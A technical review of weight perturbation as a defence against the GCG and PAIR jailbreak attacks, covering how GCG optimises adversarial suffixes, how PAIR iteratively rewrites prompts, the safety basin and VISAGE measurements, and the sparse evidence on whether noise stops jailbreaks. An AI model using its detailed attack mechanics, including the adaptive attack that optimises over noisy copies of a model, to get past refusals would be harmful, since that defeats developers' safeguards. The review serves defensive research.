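# Weight perturbation as a defence against GCG and PAIR jailbreak attacks

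## What are GCG, PAIR and weight perturbation?

Weight perturbation is a proposed defence against jailbreaks, the prompts that get a language model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. Whoever runs the model adds a little random noise to its weights (the parameters it learned in training) before it answers, without retraining it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed the idea in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, a study mainly about how fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) undoes a model's safety training. They took jailbreak prompts from a public collection and ran them on slightly altered copies of two open models, Llama-2 and Vicuna. At some noise settings, far fewer of the prompts worked. They called perturbing the weights before each response a "naive defense method" and warned that an attacker could build prompts against the original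 model and several perturbed copies at once. They did not test the defence against such an attacker.

The prompts came from two attacks, GCG and PAIR. GCG requires access to the model's weights and produces strings of gibberish. PAIR only requires sending the model messages and reading its replies, and it produces ordinary English. Noise in the weights may affect the two attacks differently.

### Weights, refusals and jailbreaks

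A large language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Llama-2-7B-chat, a model from Meta, has about seven billion. The model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards, so an attacker's prompts are always processed by the same function. Weight perturbation alters the weights so that the function no longer stays the same.

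A model trained on text from across the web can produce much of what is on the web, including instructions for crimes. Developers therefore train it further to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. One common method is instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good replies. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model to give the kinds of reply that people preferred. This further training works well against plain requests. Peng and colleagues gave four open chat models 520 bluntly worded harmful requests, and the models failed to refuse between 0.19% and 2.5% of them.

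The refusals are a learned behaviour, though, and the harmful material is still in the weights. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, described such training as after-the-fact repair of models that can already generate harmful content. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past the repair. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, define the attacker's task as a search: given a harmful goal $G$, find any prompt $P$ such that

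$$\text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P), G) = \text{True}.$$

Under this definition, the prompt can take any form and the attacker can find it by any method, and success depends on a judge. People wrote early jailbreaks by hand, through trial and error, whereas GCG and PAIR automate the search.

### GCG

Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in July 2023. The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged, appends a string of tokens called the suffix, and optimises only those tokens.

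GCG does not aim at the harmful content itself. It aims at the first few words of the reply, which should agree to the request and restate it, along the lines of "Sure, here is" followed by whatever the user asked for. Write $q$ for the request, $x$ for the suffix, $y$ for that agreeable opening and $\theta$ for the model's weights. GCG then looks for the suffix with the smallest loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p_{\theta}(y \mid q \oplus x),$$

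where $\oplus$ means that the suffix follows the request. A small loss means that the model is likely to open its reply with $y$. Zou and colleagues' intuition is that a model which has begun by agreeing will usually carry on and deliver. They had a reason for restating the request in the target, too. A suffix that told the model to drop the question and tell a joke would also make "Sure" more probable, and would be useless to the attacker.

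Tokens are discrete, so the attacker cannot improve a suffix through small, continuous changes, and running the model on every possible single-token replacement would take too much compute. GCG instead uses the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in the input at each position. This gives a rough estimate, with little compute, of which replacements would help. GCG shortlists the most promising ones, runs a random sample of them through the model to measure the true loss, keeps the best and repeats. An older method, AutoPrompt, did nearly the same thing but fixed a single position in advance at each step. Considering all positions at once made a surprisingly large difference. When Zou and colleagues tried to force Llama-2-7B-chat to output an exact harmful string, AutoPrompt succeeded on 3% of strings and GCG on 57%.

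GCG is a white-box attack because the attacker needs the model's weights to compute gradients. The resulting suffix is usually meaningless to a human reader. It is also easily disrupted. *SmoothLLM* (2023) reports that inserting random characters amounting to 10% of a suffix cut the attack's success rate to below 1%.

GCG optimises its suffix against a loss that depends on the weights $\theta$, so adding noise to the weights might break the attack. However, suffixes can also work on models they were not optimised for. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes against several open models at once, then tried them on commercial models whose weights they had never seen. Counting an attack as successful if any one of their suffixes worked, they got harmful answers from GPT-3.5 on 86.6% of 388 behaviours, from GPT-4 on 46.9% and from Claude 2 on only 2.1%. Success on the unseen models rose during the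 first half of a run, then began to fall while the loss on the source models levelled off, which Zou and colleagues took as a sign of overfitting. Optimising a suffix over several models can evidently make it less dependent on any one of them, and the counter-attack that Peng and colleagues foresaw applies the same method to noisy copies of a model.

GCG is still a standard attack for testing defences. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a study of defences that work on a model's internal activations, opens its background section with GCG's loss and search loop.

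### PAIR

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), an attack that uses one language model to write prompts against another and needs no gradients. The attacker model receives the harmful goal and drafts a prompt, and the target model replies. A judge, usually another model, then assesses whether the exchange is a jailbreak. If it is, the attack stops. Otherwise, the attacker model receives the prompt, reply and verdict, compares the attempt with earlier ones, and drafts a new prompt. The attacker model receives the whole history, while the target receives only the new prompt. Several such conversations run in parallel.

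Chao and colleagues took their inspiration for PAIR from social engineering, the manipulation of people by persuasion and pretence. A language model writes PAIR's prompts, so they read like something a person might send and are hard to catch by looking for odd text. Chao and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. It cut GCG's success rate against Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%.

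PAIR also needs far fewer queries than GCG. It averaged ten queries per success against Vicuna and 56 against Llama-2, while GCG used around 256,000 per request. PAIR took about half a minute and three cents of API fees, while GCG took nearly two hours on a high-end graphics processor. Chao and colleagues found that most of PAIR's successes came in the first or second round of rewriting, and that later rounds added less and less. PAIR's success may therefore come as much from trying many different openings as from refining them, which matters for any defence that changes between attempts.

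PAIR's prompts tend to carry over to other models better than GCG's. Of the prompts that worked on Vicuna, 27% of PAIR's also worked on GPT-4, against 4% of GCG's, but on GPT-3.5 GCG was slightly ahead, by 57% to 52%. Chao and colleagues attribute PAIR's advantage to the meaning of its prompts, because a persuasive framing exploits weaknesses that models share from learning on similar data. If that is right, a PAIR prompt should depend less on the exact weights than a GCG suffix does. This is an inference from moving prompts between different models, as these experiments did not involve adding noise.

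### How researchers count a success

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which the attack obtains an answer that a judge classifies as harmful. The ASR depends heavily on the judge, and two kinds of judge are common.

The older way to judge whether an attack succeeded is to search the reply for refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows Zou and colleagues' practice and prints its list of phrases, which includes "I'm sorry", "I cannot", "As an AI" and "illegal". A reply that contains none of them counts as a successful attack. This method is fast and anyone can reproduce it, but it makes errors in both directions. Nonsense counts as a success if it contains none of the phrases, and a complete set of harmful instructions counts as a refusal if it ends with a note that the activity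 is illegal.

Peng and colleagues ran into the second sort of error. They tested the base version of Llama-2, which has had no safety training, and expected it to fail on every prompt. With the chat model's formatting, its measured failure rate was below 100% because it repeated the standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message, which contained phrases on the refusal list. Experiments on weight noise are especially prone to mistakes like this because enough noise will garble any model's output, and keyword detection does not distinguish garbled replies from harmful ones.

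The newer kind of judge is a language model that reads the request and the reply and decides whether the reply is a jailbreak. For the benchmark paper, Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 exchanges. Keyword detection agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time and flagged 64.2% of harmless replies as jailbreaks. Llama-3-70B, given suitable instructions, agreed with them 90.7% of the time and flagged 11.6% of harmless replies.

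Those numbers may slightly understate the accuracy of keyword detection. In the PAIR paper, Chao and colleagues had run a similar comparison on 100 exchanges and found that the keyword judge agreed with the experts 80% of the time. The larger set contained 100 innocent requests, and keyword detection counts a helpful answer to one of these as a jailbreak because it contains no apology. That probably accounts for part of the gap. Peng and colleagues chose keyword detection for its speed and pointed to an earlier user study in which it performed close to a GPT-4 judge. Even so, their ASR and the benchmark's ASR are different measurements and can't be compared directly.

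### JailbreakBench and its stored prompts

JailbreakBench is a public benchmark for attacks and defences. It contains 100 harmful requests in ten categories, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic so that researchers can check whether a defence has simply made the model refuse more. A little over half of the harmful requests are original. The rest come from earlier collections, including AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues built to test GCG.

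JailbreakBench is useful for studying weight perturbation because of its archive, which stores the prompts that each attack produced, along with the model's replies and the judge's verdicts. Researchers had often kept their attack prompts private for fear of misuse, which made results hard to reproduce. With the archive, anyone can run a prompt that GCG made for Vicuna on another model without repeating the attack. Peng and colleagues relied on this for their experiment.

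Published success rates for the two attacks on undefended models look like this:

| Source | Judge | Vicuna, GCG | Vicuna, PAIR | Llama-2-7B-chat, GCG | Llama-2-7B-chat, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Refusal phrases | 99% (7B) | – | 56% | – |
| Chao and colleagues, PAIR paper | Llama Guard | 56% (13B) | 88% (13B) | 2% | 4% |
| Chao and colleagues, benchmark paper | Llama-3-70B | 80% (13B) | 69% (13B) | 3% | 0% |

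Both models date from 2023, so these figures don't show how current systems would fare. ASR also depends heavily on the test conditions. GCG's ASR on the same Llama-2 model drops from 56% in the original paper to 2% or 3% in the later ones, and the benchmark paper attributes the drop mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. On Vicuna, PAIR's ASR is higher than GCG's in the PAIR paper but lower in the benchmark paper, although both papers use the same 100 requests.

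The low attack success rates on Llama-2 also mean that any test of whether noise stops jailbreaks on that model has a very small sample. If an attack succeeds on three of a hundred requests, the archive contains only three working prompts to test.

### Three tests of a defence

The easiest test of weight perturbation is a replay test, in which researchers take prompts made against the original model and run them unchanged on the perturbed one. The attacker doesn't adapt to the defence, so if the old prompts fail, we learn little about whether others would work. In the benchmark paper, Chao and colleagues make the general point that reused prompts give only a lower bound on what a worst-case attacker could achieve. Peng and colleagues' evidence comes from replay tests.

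A harder test lets the attacker query the defended model through its ordinary interface and see its replies, but not its weights. PAIR needs only this access. The attacker develops the prompt on the noisy model itself, so the prompt doesn't have to transfer from another model, and if one prompt fails, the attacker can try another. Much then depends on whether the noise is fresh or fixed, which Peng and colleagues' one-sentence proposal does not specify. The operator can use fresh noise, making a new random draw for every response so that the attacker faces a slightly different model each time, or fixed noise, keeping one secret draw for all responses so that the model stays the same.

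In the most demanding test, the attacker has the original weights and knows how the operator draws the noise and how large it is relative to the weights, but doesn't know the particular draw. The attacker can then make any number of perturbed copies and use GCG to search for a suffix that works on most of them. This level of access is a realistic assumption for open models such as Llama-2 and Vicuna, because anyone can download their weights.

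Assuming such a well-informed attacker is ordinary practice in computer security, where a defence has to hold even when the attacker knows how it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that language model defences should meet the same standard and be tested against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design the attack against it. They attacked 12 published defences this way and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

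## How is noise added to a model's weights, and how much can the model take?

An operator who uses weight perturbation has to decide how much noise to add. Jailbreaks still work if there is too little noise to change the model's behaviour, but too much makes the model stop refusing harmful requests and eventually stop writing coherent sentences. Most of the direct evidence on the upper limit comes from Peng and colleagues, who measured how much noise four open models could take before they stopped refusing.

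### The noise formula

The method comes from earlier research on picturing how a neural network's error changes as its weights move. Write $\theta$ for all of the model's weights and $\theta_i$ for the weights in layer $i$. The operator first draws a random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for every weight in the model. Together these numbers form a direction $d$. Within each layer, the operator then rescales the numbers so that their overall size matches that of the layer's own weights:

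$$\hat{d}_i = \frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}\,\|\theta_i\|.$$

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Finally, the operator multiplies the result by the noise scale $\alpha$ and adds it to the weights:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\hat{d}.$$

The rescaling matters because some layers have much larger weights than others. Noise of the same absolute size could change one layer drastically and have little effect on another. With the rescaling, $\alpha = 0.1$ means that the norm of the noise in each layer is a tenth of the norm of that layer's weights.

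It follows that each weight receives noise in proportion to the typical weight in its layer. If a layer has $n$ weights with a root-mean-square size of $r$, its norm is $r\sqrt{n}$. The noise then has norm $\alpha r\sqrt{n}$, spread over $n$ weights, so its standard deviation per weight is

$$\frac{\alpha r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{n}} = \alpha r.$$

Noise that is small relative to a whole layer can still be large relative to some of its weights. A matrix of 4096 by 4096 weights, a common size in models with seven billion parameters, has about 16.8 million entries. If its root-mean-square weight is 0.02, its norm is 4096 × 0.02, or 81.9. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the noise has a norm of 8.2, or 0.002 per weight, which is small for a weight of 0.02. But a weight of 0.001 typically moves by twice its own size, and changes sign nearly a third of the time.

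Peng and colleagues' plots run from $\alpha = -0.5$ to $\alpha = 0.5$. A negative $\alpha$ adds the same random numbers with their signs reversed. Since a Gaussian draw and its negative are equally likely, an operator can read the two halves of a plot as two possible draws at the same noise scale.

### The safety basin

In their main experiment, Peng and colleagues moved the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct and Vicuna-7B along random directions in 20 steps. At each step, they gave the altered model the first 80 harmful requests in AdvBench, with no jailbreak attached, and searched the replies for refusal phrases. They used deterministic sampling, so any change in the replies came from the noise.

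In all four models, altered versions near the original weights refused about as reliably as the original, but further out, refusals collapsed within a narrow range of $\alpha$. Peng and colleagues compare this drop to a step function and call the flat region around the original weights the safety basin. Its width and depth differed between models, and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion one.

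Where the basin ends depends partly on how many failures one is willing to accept. *AsFT* (2025), a study of how to keep fine-tuning from eroding safety, makes this explicit. It defines the basin along two random directions as the set of points where

$$S(\theta + \alpha\hat{d}_1 + \beta\hat{d}_2) \le S_{\text{threshold}},$$

within fixed limits on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Here $S$ is a measure of harm, usually the ASR. Because the collapse is steep, moving the threshold a little should not move the edge very far. Peng and colleagues' steps are about 0.05 apart in $\alpha$, though, so their plots can't locate the edge more finely than that.

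Results far outside the basin are harder to interpret because, at $\alpha = \pm 0.5$, Llama-2 produces strings of disconnected words, which keyword detection counts as successful attacks. Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama Guard 2, Meta's model for classifying text as safe or unsafe, and with a second set of requests based on the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI. The basin appeared each time, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of one phrase list, but this doesn't settle how much of the measured harm at large $\alpha$ is real. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, used the same classifier and cautioned that it may label incoherent text as harmful.

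The fluency of the replies is better evidence that the collapse is real. Peng and colleagues measured the perplexity of Llama-2's answers to 80 ordinary questions along one random direction, and found that it stayed low until $|\alpha|$ exceeded about 0.4. Refusals had already broken down at smaller values. The model can therefore write normal English at noise levels where it no longer reliably refuses, and an operator has to keep the noise well below that range.

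### The VISAGE score

Peng and colleagues turned the basin into a single number, which they call VISAGE. Along one random direction, it is

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim \mathcal{U}(-a,a)}\big[S_{\max} - S(\alpha)\big], \quad S < S_{\max},$$

with $a = 0.5$ and $S_{\max} = 100$ when $S$ is the ASR in per cent. In words, pick noise scales evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, measure how far the ASR falls short of 100% at each one, and take the average. A higher score means a safer neighbourhood. Each published score is a mean over three random directions. In a check on Llama-2, the mean over three directions came close to the mean over eight.

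The scores also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's message:

| Model | Default system prompt | No system prompt | Llama-2's system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 80.68 | 85.32 |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | – | 81.10 | 90.40 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 | 74.11 | 20.78 | 85.66 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 | 82.04 | 64.90 | 73.69 |
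| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | 82.03 | 56.13 | 80.18 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.37 | 73.56 | 81.62 |

The paper gives two scores for Vicuna-7B-v1.5, 77.37 in the table on system prompts and 73.26 in the table on fine-tuning, and doesn't explain the difference. Vicuna ranks below Llama-2 either way. But the gap of about four points is nearly as large as the effect of removing Llama-2's system prompt, so small differences between scores probably mean little. Large differences are more informative. The older Mistral model loses most of its score without a system prompt, so an operator who changed the prompt after choosing $\alpha$ could end up with a much less reliable model.

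VISAGE is of limited use for choosing $\alpha$, because an operator adding noise needs to know the width of the range over which the model still refuses. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest a separate measure of width for future work. Taken literally, the condition $S < S_{\max}$ excludes every point where all the requests succeed, so a model that refused everything up to $\alpha = 0.1$ and nothing beyond would score 100, the same as a model that refused everything up to 0.5. If the excluded points are counted, the first model scores 20.

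An average over directions is also the wrong statistic for a defence that draws a new direction for every response, because the operator needs to know how often a draw turns out badly. If refusals held up in all three of the directions tested, as many as 63% of directions could still be bad, at 95% confidence. If they held up in all of 100 directions, that upper limit would fall to 3%. (Both figures are calculated by treating the directions as independent trials.) *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses 100 directions to compute its VISAGE scores and chooses the range of $\alpha$ separately for each model, but it reports the average because its subject is fine-tuning.

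### Two draws at the same noise scale

Peng and colleagues print sample replies from Llama-2 at five points along one direction. At $\alpha = -0.25$, the model correctly answered an easy question about a company's spending, but it also complied with a request for a tutorial on creating and distributing viruses, beginning a list of guidelines. This was a plain AdvBench request that the original model refused.

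At $\alpha = +0.25$, the model refused the harmful request. It also failed to add $8,000 and half of $8,000 in the spending question, responding that the question didn't contain enough information.

These are single replies along a single direction, so we can't use them to estimate how often either failure happens. They do show that $\alpha$ alone doesn't determine the outcome. An operator who drew noise at a scale of 0.25 would be equally likely to get either of these models. One of them answers a harmful request without a jailbreak, which is worse than having no defence. A scale of 0.25 is therefore too large for Llama-2, at least along this direction, even though the model remains fluent.

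### What happens to the model's other abilities

Peng and colleagues also tested how noise affects the model's knowledge, using three subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam: abstract algebra, American history and American foreign policy. As they moved Llama-2's weights along one random direction, the score for each subject followed a different curve. The algebra score had a peak at $\alpha = 0.2$, and the foreign policy score was slightly higher at 0.15 than with the original weights. None of the curves showed the sudden drop seen in refusals.

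With one direction and a few multiple-choice subjects, a score can easily rise by luck, so the results don't show that noise improves algebra. But because the curves are uneven, an operator can't use one subject's score as a guide to the rest. The curves also fit poorly with the description in the paper's abstract, where capability peaks at the original weights and declines gradually from there.

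Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about capability. They tested newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, on MMLU, school mathematics, programming and AdvBench. Each ability had its own basin, with a flat floor and a steep edge. They attributed the disagreement to how capability was measured. According to them, Peng and colleagues used the probabilities the model assigned to answers, which change smoothly as the weights move. Chen and colleagues instead had the model write an answer and marked it right or wrong. The probability of the right answer can fall for some time before the model gives a different one.

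If that explanation is correct, a little noise harms users less than the MMLU curves suggest, because users see the written answers. They would still notice some change. Chen and colleagues found that within the basin, the wording of a reply often changed while its final answer stayed correct, even when the model always picked its most probable token.

Their raw scores for Qwen2.5-7B give some idea of the margins. Safety on AdvBench stayed perfect up to noise of 0.001 per weight, and the mathematics and MMLU scores did not move up to 0.0015. Programming was the most fragile:

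| Noise per weight | Programming score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 0.89 |
| 0.002 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 0.006 | 0 |

These are absolute noise sizes, unlike Peng and colleagues' $\alpha$, which is relative to each layer. If every layer had the root-mean-square weight of 0.02 from the example above, a noise size of 0.001 would correspond to $\alpha = 0.05$ and 0.006 to $\alpha = 0.3$. Real layers differ, so this conversion is rough. By this conversion, Qwen's programming performance would fall by two points at $\alpha = 0.1$ and by 14 at $\alpha = 0.2$.

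The study also attaches a statistical guarantee to its basins. It reports with 99% confidence that noise of 0.01 per weight leaves Qwen's AdvBench score exactly unchanged in over 90% of directions. That is well above the noise level at which the raw scores show programming ability at zero, and elsewhere the paper gives the size of the same safety basin as 0.003 and 0.03. The raw scores are the better guide until someone reconciles these figures.

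### Newer models and fine-tuned models

The relative size of the basins matters as much as their absolute size. Chen and colleagues found that the safety basin in Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 was about as wide as the basin for general language ability, but in the Mistral model it was much narrower than the language basin. Noise could therefore remove Mistral's refusals while leaving it able to carry out a harmful request, whereas the Llama and Qwen models would tend to lose both abilities at about the same noise level. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family also had wider basins. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, barely had a basin at all, and the 32-billion-parameter model's basins were nearly twice as wide as those of the 7-billion-parameter model.

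Random noise disturbs a model much less than a deliberate change of the same size. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction to move the weights in, even the smallest step they tried destroyed every ability they measured. Random noise is extremely unlikely to point in that direction, because a model with billions of weights has billions of independent directions.

In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they targeted specific weights. They estimated how strongly each weight affects a model's refusals, then added Gaussian noise either to the most influential weights or to the same number picked at random. Without noise, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 15.3% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. Noise on a random 5% of the weights raised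 this to 16.5%, while noise on the most influential 5% raised it to 62.0%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from 2025, the rate rose from 3.2% to 4.2% with noise on random weights and to 36.2% with noise on the most influential ones.

This is some evidence that more recent models also tolerate random noise, but it does not test the safety basin, because Peng and colleagues' method disturbs every weight, including the influential ones that Qi and colleagues' random selections mostly missed. A variant of the defence could add noise to all the other weights and leave the influential ones unchanged. The model might then tolerate more noise before its refusals fail, though an operator would have to check whether the noise still disrupted jailbreaks.

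Fine-tuning can change a model's tolerance considerably. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) computed VISAGE for models fine-tuned in different ways, over the same range of $\alpha$ as Peng and colleagues. LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, scored 21.1. Two methods designed to preserve safety scored 28.8 and 32.1, and the paper's own method scored 56.1. Many operators run a fine-tuned version of an open model, and they can't assume it will withstand the same noise as the original.

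Developers may also be able to train a model to tolerate noise. Chen and colleagues trained a small language model of 127 million parameters while adding fresh noise to its weights at every step. After training, noise of 0.035 per weight raised its prediction loss from 3.11 to 3.52, while the same noise raised a conventionally trained model's loss from 3.05 to 7.41. Weight perturbation as a defence requires no retraining, so this would be an extra step. It could also backfire, because a model trained to behave the same way under noise might still follow a jailbreak prompt when noise is added.

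### Why noise in the activations is a different matter

Shahani and Scheutz added noise to a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that it computes while processing text, and left the weights alone. At each layer $l$ they replaced the activations $A_l$ with

$$A'_l = A_l + \epsilon_l, \quad \epsilon_l \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

and drew new noise every time the model ran. They gave the models harmful requests, again without jailbreaks, and had Llama Guard 2 judge the replies. The table shows the highest average rate of harmful replies for each model over 12 trials:

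| Model | Without noise | With noise | $\sigma$ at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 31% | 0.0095 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 32% | 0.0075 |
| Gemma 2B | 5% | 31% | 0.20 |
| Gemma 7B | 6% | 26% | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2% | 16% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 12% | 26% | 0.00325 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 30% | 35% | 0.009 |

These results don't carry over directly to weight perturbation, for reasons to do with both the experiment and the noise. If they did, they would suggest that adding noise as a defence could make a model more harmful.

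For each model, Shahani and Scheutz searched for values of $\sigma$ that changed the results significantly while leaving the text coherent, then tested within that range. They showed that harmful noise levels exist, but did not try to find the largest harmless one. At the low end of the range, the effect was slight. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 1.8% of replies were harmful at the lowest noise level, compared with 1% without noise. The values of $\sigma$ are absolute, and the ones in the table differ by a factor of about 300, so there is no general way to convert them to $\alpha$.

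The two kinds of noise also act differently. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. If the operator adds a noise matrix $E$ to the weights, the output becomes

$$(W + E)h = Wh + Eh.$$

The disturbance $Eh$ depends on the input $h$. When each entry of $E$ has standard deviation $s$, each entry of $Eh$ has standard deviation $s\|h\|$, so larger inputs get larger disturbances. For two inputs $h$ and $h'$, corresponding entries of the disturbances have covariance $s^2\,(h \cdot h')$, so similar inputs get similar disturbances. Weight noise produces a slightly different model, which behaves consistently until the operator draws new noise. Activation noise, by contrast, has the same size for every input and is independent from one moment to the next.

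A 200-token reply involves 200 separate draws of activation noise at every layer, but only one draw of weight noise. Any of the activation draws might stop the model from refusing. Activation noise may therefore disrupt refusals more than weight noise of comparable strength, but neither study measured both kinds on the same model.

In most of Shahani and Scheutz's models, harmful replies became more frequent while the text was still readable, as they did in Peng and colleagues' example at $\alpha = -0.25$. The exception was Qwen2.5, which under activation noise went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent text or no text at all. Shahani and Scheutz found no noise level in between at which it gave harmful answers. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5's safety basin is as wide as its language basin. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that the reinforcement learning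 in Qwen2.5's safety training made its refusals more robust, but this is only a hypothesis because Qwen2.5 also differs from Qwen2 in its training data and architecture.

### The cost of a new draw for every response

The extra work of running the defence depends mostly on how often the operator changes the noise. No measurements are available, so the figures here are estimates. A model with seven billion weights, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 14 GB. Each time the noise changes, the operator has to generate seven billion random numbers, read the original weights and write 14 GB of altered ones. The server also needs to keep a clean copy of the weights, which doubles the memory to 28 GB. Subtracting the old noise instead would save that memory, but would leave small rounding errors that accumulate with each change.

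Adding noise to the weights once per reply adds little delay when the model serves one user at a time. A graphics processor that moves two terabytes of data per second would need about 14 milliseconds to read and write the 14 GB of weights, plus the time to generate the random numbers. Generating a single token already requires reading all the weights, which takes about seven milliseconds. The extra memory traffic therefore takes about as long as generating two more tokens, which few people would notice in a reply of several hundred.

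Commercial services, however, process many users' requests together in a batch, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for everyone in the batch. This only works if all the requests use the same weights. If 32 users each had their own random noise, the server would need 448 GB for the altered copies of the weights, and would have to read all of it to give each user one more token. Regenerating each user's noise from a stored seed would save the memory, but the server would have to produce 224 billion random numbers per step.

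Sharing one draw across a batch takes less computation, but requests usually join and leave a batch at different times, so a new draw would change the model partway through some replies. The intermediate results that servers keep for earlier tokens would also be out of date, because they were computed with the old weights. A compromise is to keep a few altered copies of the model in memory and assign each request to one at random. Each copy takes another 14 GB, and splitting the traffic between copies makes the batches smaller.

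Fixed noise avoids most of these problems. The operator alters the weights once, before loading the model, and each response takes as much computation as it did without the defence. The operator can also test the altered model in advance and discard it if it answers plain harmful requests, as Llama-2 did at $\alpha = -0.25$. However, an attacker can keep probing the same model.

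## What happened when GCG and PAIR prompts were run on perturbed models?

The direct evidence that weight noise stops jailbreaks is one paragraph and two plots near the end of Peng and colleagues' paper. They ran stored GCG and PAIR prompts from JailbreakBench on Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 while moving each model's weights along a random direction. For both models, some perturbed versions resisted the prompts much better than the original. But they had only six prompts for Llama-2, and two of those already failed on the original model.

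### The published curves

The experiment followed the procedure used to map the safety basin, with the same 20 steps, deterministic sampling and keyword detection, but used jailbreak prompts instead of plain harmful requests.

Peng and colleagues published the results as plots, without a table, so exact attack success rates for particular values of α are not available. The only rate in the text is 66.67%, for Llama-2 without noise. Their code runs the AdvBench experiment by default, and its instructions list no saved results for the jailbreak prompts. Anyone who wants the numbers would probably have to rerun the experiment.

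Conference slides by Peng and colleagues reprint both plots. The vertical axis for Llama-2 runs from 0 to 100, while the one for Vicuna has a label every ten points, starting at 30. If Vicuna's curve had dropped to 20, the axis would almost certainly have a label there, so more than a fifth of the prompts seem to have jailbroken even the best perturbed version of Vicuna.

### How many prompts came from each attack

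Peng and colleagues don't divide their results by attack, but their six prompts were probably four from PAIR and two from GCG. In the first version of the benchmark paper, Chao and colleagues reported that PAIR succeeded on four of 100 requests against Llama-2 and GCG on two, which adds up to the same total. The archive's third source, a popular handwritten template, succeeded on none.

The dates are also consistent with this. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of software packages, dates the benchmark's first release to 27 March 2024 and version 1.0.0 to 13 June. Peng and colleagues first posted their paper in May. At the success rates in the later version of the benchmark paper, 3% for GCG and 0% for PAIR, they would have had only three prompts.

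| | Llama-2 test | Vicuna test |
|---|---|---|
| Model that Peng and colleagues perturbed | Llama-2-7B-chat | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 |
| Model that the prompts were made for | Llama-2-7B-chat | Vicuna-13B-v1.5 |
| PAIR prompts (inferred) | 4 | 82 |
| GCG prompts (inferred) | 2 | 58 |
| Effect of one prompt on the ASR | 16.7 points | 0.7 points |
| ASR without noise | 66.67% | Plotted only |

If this split is right, at most two of the four prompts that worked on the unperturbed Llama-2 came from GCG, and the rest came from PAIR. The evidence that noise disrupts GCG prompts on the model they were optimised for therefore comes from at most two prompts, and possibly none.

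The plots can't show whether noise affects one attack more than the other, because each curve pools the GCG and PAIR prompts. If the ASR on Llama-2 fell from four in six to two in six at some noise level, the two prompts that stopped working could both be GCG prompts, both PAIR prompts, or one of each. Only a fall to one in six or lower would prove that a PAIR prompt had stopped working, and that conclusion would depend on the inferred split between GCG and PAIR prompts.

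There were so few prompts because Llama-2 is hard to jailbreak. Chao and colleagues counted 12.8 million queries to Llama-2 for every GCG success, compared with 442,000 for Vicuna. PAIR needed 2,205 queries per success on Llama-2 and 60 on Vicuna. They think Llama-2 is harder to attack because Meta fine-tuned it on jailbreak prompts. At those rates, finding 100 working prompts for Llama-2 would take about 220,000 queries with PAIR, which is feasible, but nearly 1.3 billion with GCG.

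### What six prompts can show

With six prompts, the ASR can take only seven values, from 0% to 100% in steps of 16.7 points. A smooth-looking dip in the curve may come from a single prompt that no longer works.

If we treat the six prompts as a sample of all the jailbreaks an attacker might make for Llama-2, four successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate of about 30% to 90% (the 95% Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples). If none of the six worked at some noise level, the interval there would be 0% to 39%, which would still overlap the first.

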